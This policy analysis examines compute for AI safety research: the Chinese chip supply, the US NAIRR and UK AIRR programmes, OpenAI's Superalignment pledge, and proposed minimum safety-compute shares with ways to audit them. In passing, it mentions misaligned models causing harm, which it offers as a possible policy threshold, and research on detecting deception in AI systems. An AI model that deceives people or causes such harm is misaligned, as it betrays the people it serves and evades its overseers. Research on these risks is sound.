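The argument for domestic supply starts with the unreliability of foreign supply. The US government has banned, allowed and taxed chip sales to China within a year, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026 without explaining why. A country that had built its data centres around H200s would now be short of replacements.

Guaranteed customers can also help Huawei improve its chips, because Chinese developers who run demanding models on Ascend find faults that Huawei can fix in CANN and in later designs. Epoch AI thinks this process could make the chips better than their specifications suggest, though it is still at an early stage. The state newspaper Global Times, in *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*, argues that domestic chips don't yet need to match foreign ones individually, because joint work on hardware and software can make up the difference.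 It goes too far when it places the speed and cost-effectiveness of the result in the world's top tier, since the rival chip's output is 2.7 times the Ascend's by DeepSeek's own figures.

Beijing may also have motives other than industrial policy. Analysts quoted by DW (2026) thought it was holding back H200 approvals to win further concessions on US technology controls.

Chinese users face a shortage of chips while they wait for domestic ones to improve. Admitting the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would quickly relieve it, but would also take orders away from Huawei. Together, those H200s can perform about two-thirds as many operations per second as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The wait for comparable domestic chips is likely to be long, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

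### What Chinese safety researchers have

China has active safety groups, including the alignment team at Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. In its 2023 paper *Safe RLHF*, the Peking University team used one server with eight A800s to train a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful while limiting harmful answers. Work on that scale could probably move to Ascend chips if someone adapted the software.

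Some academic institutes can use far more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips* describes a project by Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen that used a cluster of at least 1,000 chips. Post-training adjusts a model after its main training run, and developers use this stage to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The project was not about safety, but a safety group with a similar partnership could study that process on a very large model. Huawei would presumably have some influence over which studies went ahead.

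It is unclear how common such access is. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, from Hugging Face, found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models, and recorded only one notable developer, Zhipu, as documenting training on Ascend chips. The size of Shenzhen's voucher budget also does not show how much of the money reaches universities. A list of voucher recipients by institution type and research field would show whether any of it reaches safety groups.

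## Publicly funded computers for researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom

Shenzhen's vouchers help researchers rent chips that other organisations own. Governments can also buy or borrow accelerators and decide who uses them, as the United States does through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) and the United Kingdom does through the AI Research Resource (AIRR). An agency that allocates computing time can give it directly to safety researchers, without waiting for a larger chip supply to lower prices. NAIRR did this when it began in 2024, but both programmes now emphasise using AI for scientific discovery, and neither publishes how much of its computing time goes to safety.

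### The US pilot and its donated hardware

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. NSF gathered time on machines that federal agencies already ran instead of building a new computer, and added cloud credits and other services from companies and non-profits. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. Some of them limited what researchers could use their contributions for.

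| Contributor | Contribution to the pilot | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Time on the Summit supercomputer | General |
| Nvidia | $24 million of computing on its cloud platform | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits | General, with tools for trustworthy AI |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of credits for its models | AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
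| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU hours | Training a model for scientific research |
| Anthropic | API access for 10 researchers | Climate-related projects |

OpenAI's credits were the only credits on NSF's list set aside for safety, and were worth about 2% as much as the Nvidia and Microsoft contributions combined. They pay for queries to OpenAI's models, which suits evaluators but not interpretability groups. Safety researchers could also compete for the general resources.

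At first they had an advantage in that competition. NSF and the Department of Energy opened the pilot with a call for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*, lists its five goals:

- testing and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making trained models more interpretable and private
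- protecting models against adversarial attacks, in which someone designs inputs to make a model fail
- assuring that models reflect societal values and obey safety guarantees

These goals cover most kinds of safety research that need a computer. The agencies said they might also accept related projects in healthcare, the environment, education and other areas.

Researchers applied through an online portal. The agencies reviewed proposals every two weeks, which is quick enough for a group with a two-year grant, and planned to continue until the computing time for the call ran out. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that non-profits could take part as well as universities, so the pilot was open to many of the safety groups that university-only programmes exclude.

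The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF has not published how many of their projects were on safety or how many computing hours those projects received. The first call gave priority to safety, but this is weak evidence of what safety researchers received, especially since that call closed on March 1, 2024, and a general call was due to follow that spring.

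NSF could produce such a figure. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). NSF has a written proposal for each project, and it could publish the definition of safety it used, since people can disagree about what counts.

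### The $35 million operations centre

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent. In September the agency awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The Operations Center will coordinate the organisations that supply computers, build a single national portal, train users and give them technical help (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

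The award provides $7 million a year for organisation and support. The amount of computing available still depends on what agencies and companies contribute. If a donor withdraws, the centre can help researchers move their work to another machine, but it can't use this award to replace the lost chips in any significant number.

One of NAIRR's four goals is still interpretability, security and trust. But the centre's deputy director, Ashley Atkins, told Bruch that it is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Safety groups may therefore have to compete with projects on fusion or medicine that fit the administration's priorities more closely.

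Researchers also need salaries, so free computing time is of little use to a group that has lost the grant that paid its staff. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF has terminated many research grants since April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes.

### Britain's machines and the promised expansion

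The UK government bought dedicated machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR). The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class accelerator with a general-purpose processor. The AIRR's other original computer, Dawn at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel accelerators, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

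The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes this as an increase from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", where one exaFLOPS is a quintillion operations per second.

Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR at 3.77 exaFLOPS, compared with DSIT's 21 for Isambard-AI, but the two figures are based on different operations. Isambard-AI reaches 21 only if DSIT counted 8-bit arithmetic and assumed the sparsity shortcut that US export rules exclude. Nagar and Eaves equate their 3.77 exaFLOPS with roughly 5,000 H100s, which implies that they counted slower 16-bit arithmetic without the shortcut. Measured in chips, the two programmes were about the same size in 2025.

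420 exaFLOPS equals about 106,000 H100s by DSIT's measure. A single leading model required roughly that many GPUs in 2025, so the expanded AIRR would still not let outside researchers reproduce the most advanced systems of 2030, though it would allow many smaller experiments.

The University of Cambridge has launched Zenith, the first part of the expansion. The government announced £36 million for it in January 2026, to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold with AMD's MI355X accelerators (*DSIT's Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The rest of the expansion is less certain, because DSIT planned most of the spending for 2027 and later, and the government that published the roadmap left office in 2026.

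### Who can use the British machines

Use of the AIRR is free, but the work must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. The hours available depend on the route:

| Route | GPU hours | Time to use them | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Researchers from universities, companies and other UK organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Small and medium-sized organisations developing AI products |
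| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Larger research partnerships |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Projects that match the government's AI for Science priorities |

Gateway provides enough time to run four H100-class chips continuously for three months, which is ample for a small interpretability or fine-tuning project but poorly suited to training experiments. The four training runs in *Alignment Pretraining* would take about 41,000 H100 hours, or just over 10,000 each. Gateway would cover slightly less than one run, and all four together would fall short of the 50,000-hour minimum for the larger routes. A university team could reach that minimum by training a fifth version of the model, but it would have to wait for another call. In November 2026, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page linked to guidance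 only for Gateway and Rapid Access.

The larger routes also require more from applicants. For Innovator, the leader of an academic project had to be at least a lecturer or equivalent, according to UKRI, the national research funder. Doctoral students and researchers on junior contracts therefore needed a senior colleague to lead the application. Applicants for AI Open Access had to agree to review up to five rival applications within three to four weeks (UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*). A large university department can do that work more easily than a non-profit with three employees.

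AI Open Access did not name safety as a priority. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists medicine, engineering biology, materials, fusion, quantum technology and a broader category for AI-driven research and discovery. A safety group could try to qualify under that broader category, perhaps by proposing to use AI to look for faults in other models. A study of how training data affects a model's behaviour would be harder to fit.

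### What safety researchers asked for and what they got

AI governance experts recommended that the UK government's Future of Compute Review, published in 2023, support more computing capacity for universities, especially for research on AI safety, security and beneficial applications. Their submission, *Future of compute review*, also proposed access to trained models through APIs. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, advised the review to help outside researchers examine powerful models and suggested additional checks on applicants for larger amounts of compute.

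Two years later, the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies and research, offered time on Isambard-AI. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists four priority areas: fundamental AI research (especially AI that controls robots or other physical systems), biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Safety is not a listed priority, though an interpretability project could count as fundamental research, and a test of whether a model helps people build weapons could count as national security. A panel would still have compared both with projects closer to the priorities.

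The call's eligibility rules also excluded much of the field. Applicants had to work at a university or public research organisation, which left out non-profits. They also needed experience using GPUs for advanced AI research, and had to show that they were held back by a lack of computing power rather than expertise. A theory group that wanted to run its first large experiment would have struggled to qualify. Applicants also had only a week to apply.

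DSIT guaranteed compute for one safety organisation, the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI). Under the 2025 roadmap, AISI has a dedicated share of the AIRR for testing advanced models and studying their risks, and AISI decides how to use it. The roadmap does not include the size of that share. Outside researchers benefit only if AISI works with them or gives them some of its computing time.

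AISI has supported outside researchers mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits to go with the grants.

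Those credits would buy about 1.6 million H200 hours, assuming $1.30 to the pound and the end-of-2025 rental price of $4.00 an hour. That is enough for about 40 studies the size of *Alignment Pretraining*, and about 3% of the hours Isambard-AI can provide in a year. Split equally among 60 projects, the credits would give each about 27,000 hours, which falls in the gap between Gateway and the larger AIRR routes. The grants can also pay for engineers and small fees, which free computing time does not cover.

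The Alignment Project is the best match for safety researchers' needs in either country, but applications have closed. AISI says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

Nvidia made a larger offer in October 2026, pledging computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of it is meant for the wider safety community, and the rest for projects at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. At $4.00 per GPU-hour, $50 million a year would buy 12.5 million GPU-hours, about a quarter of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

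The pledge states a field, an annual value and a period, so it is more specific than anything DSIT has promised to outside safety researchers. How much computing time it provides depends on the price Nvidia sets for each hour. When Nvidia announced the pledge, the cloud providers and the technical and commercial terms were still undecided, according to wallstreet-online's *250 Millionen US-Dollar*. Because the pledge is a donation, researchers would have little recourse if Nvidia delivered less than it promised.

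### More old chips or fewer new ones

A programme with a fixed budget must also choose which chips to buy. For researchers who study the largest open-weight models, the choice often depends on memory. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB (141 GB per chip), so it can hold the model with about 128 GB left for the text being processed. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, which is too little to hold the model.

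The next table adds AMD's MI355X and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's largest. The MI355X has 288 GB of memory, according to Neowin's *DAWN supercomputer to get sixfold processing increase with AMD MI355X chips*.

| Chips | Total memory | Holds 1 trillion parameters | Holds 1.6 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | No | No |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | Yes | No |
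| 4 MI355Xs | 1,152 GB | Yes | No |
| 16 H100s in two servers | 1,280 GB | Yes | No |
| 8 MI355Xs | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes |

Researchers with older chips can get around the limit by spreading the model over two H100 servers, which gives them twice the arithmetic speed of eight H200s. But the servers exchange data more slowly than chips inside one machine do, and the researchers need permission to use 16 chips at once. A programme that had 100 H100 servers but allowed each project only one could not support any work on the full model.

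They can also round each parameter to half a byte, which shrinks the model to 500 GB and lets it fit on eight H100s. Rounding slightly changes the model's calculations. This may not matter to someone comparing two ways of prompting the model, but it matters more to an interpretability researcher studying the released model's internals or an evaluator looking for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

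Newer chips can also cost less for the same amount of computing. A programme with $2.16 million could buy 80 H200s at $27,000 each, or 54 of Nvidia's newer B300s at the $40,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. If a B300 is at least as fast as a B200, it does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200. The 54 B300s would then do as much as 122 H200s, over 50% more than the 80 H200s. For training, H200s would be the better buy only if they cost less than about $17,600 each.

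Many safety projects could not use that extra speed. A group examining a model with 7 billion parameters needs only a fraction of one chip's memory. If each group takes a whole chip, the programme can serve 80 such groups at a time with H200s but only 54 with B300s. Operators can divide a chip among several users, but someone has to set this up and keep one user's work from slowing another's.

The best purchase for safety research is therefore many older chips, if the programme can get them at a real discount, and a few servers with enough memory for the largest open-weight models. In the LessWrong analysis of safety papers, nearly two-thirds of the work needed no model or only a weaker one, which suggests that the older chips would be well used. DSIT's roadmap adopted a similar principle, combining the most powerful chips for large training runs with more efficient or specialised ones for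 lighter work. Waiting for subsidised factories to make the chips would add years of delay without making them more suitable.

### Ageing, queues and staff

Public computers fall behind the cutting edge quickly. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. A machine that drops in rank still runs as fast as before. It loses value when new open-weight models are too large for its memory, or when repairs and electricity cost more than a replacement would.

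When a machine reaches the end of its life, a programme needs money to replace it. DSIT warned in July 2025 that most of Britain's public research computers would reach that point within 18 months, and promised regular replacement. In the United States, the Department of Energy retired Summit, one of the NAIRR pilot's original machines, before the pilot was a year old. Summit ran on V100s, which are two generations behind the H100.

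Replacing a computer can also disrupt research. By November 2026, the official AIRR page listed Zenith instead of Dawn as Cambridge's machine. A group that moves from Dawn to Zenith must adapt its software from Intel's chips to AMD's, and neither company's chips run CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI researchers use.

DSIT said older British systems were routinely oversubscribed, so some researchers went elsewhere or planned smaller studies. But a government-commissioned evaluation found that the AIRR's early capacity met demand, with 43 universities running 414 projects. Salmon reports that demand now appears to be close to capacity, partly because the Sovereign AI Unit also gives computing time to start-ups. The evaluation's published totals, as Salmon gives them, include no figure for safety research.

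Isambard-AI can provide at most 47.7 million GPU hours a year. Thirty-four projects with the AI Open Access maximum of 1.4 million hours would use nearly all of it, while the same number of hours would support almost 4,800 Gateway projects. DSIT's allocation principles favour "big bets over small wins", so small safety groups could still be short of computing time after the expansion.

Forecasts of future demand are little help in planning for this. According to another government-commissioned study cited by Salmon, Britain's current demand is 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, and national programmes meet about 15% of it. Fifteen per cent of the lower figure is about 5 billion hours, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. Either the demand estimate is far too high, or the 15% measures something other than hours, such as the share of users who rely on national machines.

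Researchers also need staff who can help them use the machines. A doctoral student who has only used a single desktop GPU may need weeks of help to spread a training run over 64 accelerators, and a Gateway allocation lasts only three months. NAIRR's new centre will provide training and technical support, and DSIT plans a network of national supercomputing centres that would do the same in Britain.

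Without such help, computing time tends to go to institutions that already have experts. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive US universities accounted for 71% of users and about three-quarters of the time used on NSF's shared national computers between 2014 and 2023. NAIRR may reach more widely, since it has served teams in every state, but that does not show how the hours were divided.

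### The case against public compute, and the replies

Nagar and Eaves support public compute but argue that the American programmes are far too small. NAIRR's 5,000 H100s probably cannot meet the needs of the country's whole research community, let alone other public users. For safety research, however, the total amount of compute matters less than the share allocated to it. Running all year, 5,000 H100s could support more than 1,000 studies the size of *Alignment Pretraining*, and even 2% of that time would be enough for about 20.

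Another objection is that public money strengthens the companies that already dominate AI. Davies and Vipra warn in *Computing Commons* (2025) that governments usually have to buy these companies' chips or pay for their cloud services. They recommend that governments keep industry lobbyists away from public compute strategy, consider conditions on users' access, and make purchases part of a wider plan to support competition. Britain has bought from Intel and AMD as well as Nvidia, which reduces its dependence on one supplier but leaves researchers with more software to adapt.

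Donated compute can also create a conflict of interest for safety researchers when the donor is the company whose models they test. A group that relies on OpenAI's credits might hesitate to publish a damaging result about OpenAI before applying for more credits. Publicly owned machines avoid this conflict when the research uses open-weight models.

Davies and Vipra also raise concerns about data centres' growing demand for energy and water, and recommend requiring environmental commitments from suppliers and users. The public machines are now a small part of that demand. Isambard-AI's accelerators draw roughly 4 megawatts at full power, compared with 170 megawatts for Huawei's site at Horinger. The environmental concern will matter more if the AIRR grows twentyfold.

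Sceptics may also doubt that the spending is worthwhile. Consultants working for the UK government estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public money spent on AI compute, and about two-fifths of AIRR users said it had led to new innovations, products or services. These measures are a poor guide to the value of safety research, because a test that keeps a dangerous model off the market, unlike a new drug, generates no revenue for an economist to count.

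Nagar and Eaves offer a better justification. They describe scientific knowledge as a public good, meaning that anyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for others, so the people who produce it receive little of its value. A published method for detecting deception in AI systems is a good example, because every developer can use it without paying the group that found it. Private investors therefore have little reason to provide the computing time.

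Expanding public computers would not give outsiders access to companies' unreleased models. Both submissions to the 2023 review asked for ways to let outsiders study powerful models safely. AISI's staff now have priority access to leading models, but an academic with a million hours on Isambard-AI still has to ask the developer for access.

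## Proposals to require compute for safety research

AI companies have far more accelerators than public programmes do, so several proposals would reserve part of a company's compute for safety research. Unlike the chip subsidies and export licences now in force, these proposals are explicitly intended to support safety, and most specify an amount of compute. The best-known amount came from a company's voluntary promise.

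### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If the company's total grew tenfold by 2027, the pledged amount would be only 2% of it.

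The pledge also had no timetable. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely rejected the team's requests for extra GPUs between reviews. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team,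 less than a year after announcing it.

According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. It is unclear whether that percentage refers to the company's 2023 compute or to a later, larger total. Old hardware makes it harder to run experiments on a company's largest models.

OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the pledge still stood and had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said many teams would contribute. The pledge's four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep it. But outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing so, and nobody can penalise the company if it fails.

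Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources' accounts agree with Leike's, though they differ on when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, took part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. According to the sources, only Sutskever had enough influence to win compute for the team. A legal minimum for safety compute would make a safety team less dependent on one executive's standing.

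### Minimum shares for customers and safety

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper by the AI Futures Project, proposed requiring leading AI companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety research. The group, which forecasts AI development, wants the US government to slow the most advanced AI research once AI can fully automate software engineering. One option in the paper would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group offers these percentages as examples and recommends testing a safety minimum of 5% to 20% sooner.

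The group uses "transparent" to mean that companies would have to publish the results of everything they ran on the safety compute, and nearly all of the code. It expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research, because companies know more than regulators do and many projects combine both. Under the publication requirement, a company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

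Auditors with access to the company's internal records would check that it had published the work. They could let it withhold some material, such as code that reveals a model's design, but would have to make sure that any advance in capability became public.

The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until the rules led to useful safety work, then raise the minimum to, for example, 25%.

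Requiring a company to publish its experiments could make the research less useful. The company may keep its best code and methods out of those experiments, so its safety researchers would study systems unlike the ones it builds. The group says it does not know how to balance publication against usefulness.

A company could also get around the customer minimum by having a customer use its models to generate training data and then buying that data, so that research would count as serving customers. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers send them.

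One worry is that China would catch up while American companies slowed down. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress depends on American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could keep the strictest minimums for about a year without Chinese cooperation. A 5% safety minimum would slow companies much less and could last longer.

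### A share that applies only when risks rise

The same month, the think tank IFP published a more cautious plan, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which sets no fixed share of compute for safety research. It proposes that the government and companies agree in advance on the risks that would justify moving compute and staff away from the most dangerous automated research. Possible thresholds include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and a series of incidents in which misaligned models cause a set amount of harm.

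If a company crossed a threshold, officials would consider ways to shift its resources to safety research, to society's defences against AI, or to wider use of existing models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would write guidelines on how to divide resources between capability and safety research. Fist and colleagues do not think current evidence justifies carrying out such a plan.

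This approach should be easier to pass than a permanent minimum because companies would give up little if the feared risks never appear. But safety researchers would get no extra compute until AI was already dangerous, and a large experiment takes months to design and run. A small permanent share would let them build up staff and methods before an emergency.

Two of the paper's other recommendations could help sooner. One is for CAISI to subsidise compute for AI companies' alignment teams through contracts with those companies. But Fist and colleagues suggest a minimum CAISI budget of $84 million a year, which must also pay for staff and testing. At $4.00 an hour, the whole budget would buy 21 million H200 hours, less than half of what Britain's Isambard-AI can provide in a year.

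The other recommendation is to set up shared machines for developing ways to verify how companies use their chips. AI companies and large cloud providers would contribute hardware, and non-profits could use it. This would give some outsiders direct access to advanced accelerators, but by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on verification.

### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

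If a company gives safety research a larger share of its compute, it must give another use a smaller share. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research. Gan models one company over 18 months, during which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

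In the model, the pace of capability research follows the square root of the compute it uses. If the company cuts the capability share from 50% to 45%, the new pace relative to the old one is:

√(45 ÷ 50) = √0.9 ≈ 0.95

Research would slow by about 5%. The company would finish less than three weeks late because its total compute doubles every six months, which partly makes up for the smaller share.

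Those five percentage points would double the safety share from 5% to 10%. Gan assumes that half of the original pace of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

0.5 + 0.5 × √(10 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.21

Safety knowledge would then grow about 21% faster. Returns diminish after that, so raising the share fivefold, from 5% to 25%, would make it grow only 62% faster.

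The company could instead take the compute from customers, which would not delay its research. Gan's main results come from this version, in which capability research keeps its 50% and customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. The next table shows the results for two assumed levels of risk.

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe, high-risk case | Chance of catastrophe, lower-risk case |
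|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Customers lose the same amount in the last two rows, but early safety work is more effective because its results reduce the danger for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less from early work, when the company's models are weaker and it has fewer chips.

Gan also works out when to take compute away from capability research. Slowing that research gives safety researchers more time, but customers must wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when the research is finished. If customers could use that compute straight away, they would lose a lot from a delay.

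If customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after the research ends, it is better to take the extra safety compute from them, and if they would receive less, some should come from capability research too. This break-even point is not a recommended share for safety or for customers during the 18 months.

The answer also depends on how the company divides its compute at the start. If capability research gets more than about 64% of it, rather than the assumed 50%, taking safety compute from research costs the company less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal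 use, so research's share could be below 64%.

The reductions in catastrophe risk follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, which assumes that safety research works well. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the risk starts at 97.9%, and raising the safety share to 14.5% reduces it only to 96.8%.

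The main version also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. The model is therefore more useful for comparing who should give up compute than for estimating how many catastrophes a safety minimum would prevent.

### Attaching a safety share to chip supply

A government that does not want to regulate AI companies directly could attach a safety requirement to the supply of chips. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. A factory subsidy or an export licence could also carry such a requirement. In the United States, the three routes would work roughly as follows:

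| Route | Legal lever | Who would receive the compute | What officials could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory subsidy | A term in the grant contract, with repayment as the penalty | Researchers chosen by a public agency | Money or chips that the manufacturer hands over |
| Export licence | A licence condition, with refusal of later licences as the penalty | Researchers chosen by a public agency | Chips set aside for each chip exported |
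| GPU tax | A tax law, plus a decision by Congress to spend the revenue on safety | Winners of research grants | Sales and import records, then each project's results |

The Commerce Department has accepted shares in return for some CHIPS Act grants, so it could presumably ask for a contribution to safety research too. A foundry such as TSMC would find it easiest to pay in cash. But Commerce has already awarded most of the money for factories, so it would have to reopen existing contracts or wait for new funding.

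CAISI's proposed contracts would subsidize companies that run AI models, but a company could use the public money to replace its own. If the government paid for 1,000 GPUs for an alignment team, the company could move 1,000 of the team's existing GPUs to product development. To prevent this, the contract would have to set a minimum for the company's own contribution and let auditors check that the company met it.

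An export licence could require the seller to set aside one chip for safety researchers for every 100 it sends to China, and officials could easily count the chips set aside. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter that ended on October 25 were equivalent to about 89,000 H200s, so this condition would have provided about 890 chips, enough for about 111 eight-chip servers.

A court might decide that requiring exporters to give researchers chips for each export violates the constitutional ban on export taxes. The supply would also be unreliable because it would depend on continued exports. Nvidia's shipments are now halted, so researchers would be getting no chips.

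Export rules could affect AI companies more directly through their data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require American companies to reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety research in order to qualify for the licence exemption for their own sites in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. But the requirement would apply only to companies with sites in those countries.

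A tax on chip imports could raise far more. The United States imported $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026, so a 0.1% tax would have raised $143 million, enough to rent about 36 million H200 hours. At that rate, a full year's revenue would rent one and a half times the capacity of Isambard-AI. During a chip shortage, the tax would give safety researchers money to compete for the existing supply, but it would not increase that supply.

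The tax also avoids much of the difficulty of monitoring companies, because nobody would have to classify the work running in a company's data centre. Tax officials would count sales, and a research agency would judge proposals, as the National Science Foundation does for its public computers. However, Congress could keep the tax and spend the money on something else.

### Telling safety work from capability work

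Any rule that applies inside a company has to define safety research, and the definition will be disputed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, uses people's ratings to improve a model's answers. OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists it as a technique for aligning AI, but the method also makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell. A company could reasonably count this work as either safety research or product development.

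The AI Futures Project's publication rule avoids much of this dispute by reducing the reward for cheating. As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors verify the purpose of the work and estimate how much the discoveries would improve the company's models. The government could then adjust the minimum if companies gained too much. This would protect secret code better than publication would, but it would depend more on the auditors' judgement.

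A company could also meet a minimum by relabelling work it already does. Anthropic's estimate that safety accounts for 6% of its research compute relied on best-effort labels. Gan adds that the company plans its compute as a single pool rather than by workload. Under a 5% minimum, such a company might not have to change anything if it labelled its work generously.

The percentages are shares of different totals, which matters as much as what is labelled safety research. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because that target covers budgets rather than compute, companies could meet it partly by paying salaries. The AI Futures Project's 25% is a share of all compute, including what customers use, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only. If research took three-quarters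 of Anthropic's compute, the 6% would be 4.5% of the total.

Outsiders cannot calculate these shares from published papers. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that companies publish little of the work that improves their leading models. A count of papers therefore omits much of the capability research and overstates the safety share.

Technical checks can help with only part of the problem. According to Fist and colleagues, power meters may be able to distinguish a data centre that trains models from one that runs them for customers, although a company might disguise the difference. Meters could not distinguish safety training from capability training. The training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, differed from ordinary ones mainly in their training text. An auditor could rerun a sample of jobs to confirm that a company had described them accurately,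 but someone would still have to judge the purpose of those jobs.

Auditors therefore need access to staff and internal records. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies. Gan reports that six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, agreeing to let independent auditors assess their safety controls. The accord does not require the companies to set aside compute for safety research, but the same auditors could check a minimum share if the government set one.

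### What outside researchers would get

A company could meet any of these minimums by giving the compute to its own employees. An advantage is that employees can study unreleased models that outsiders cannot run. Outsiders would still benefit from any code and results the company had to publish, but a non-profit that needed accelerators for its own experiments would get none.

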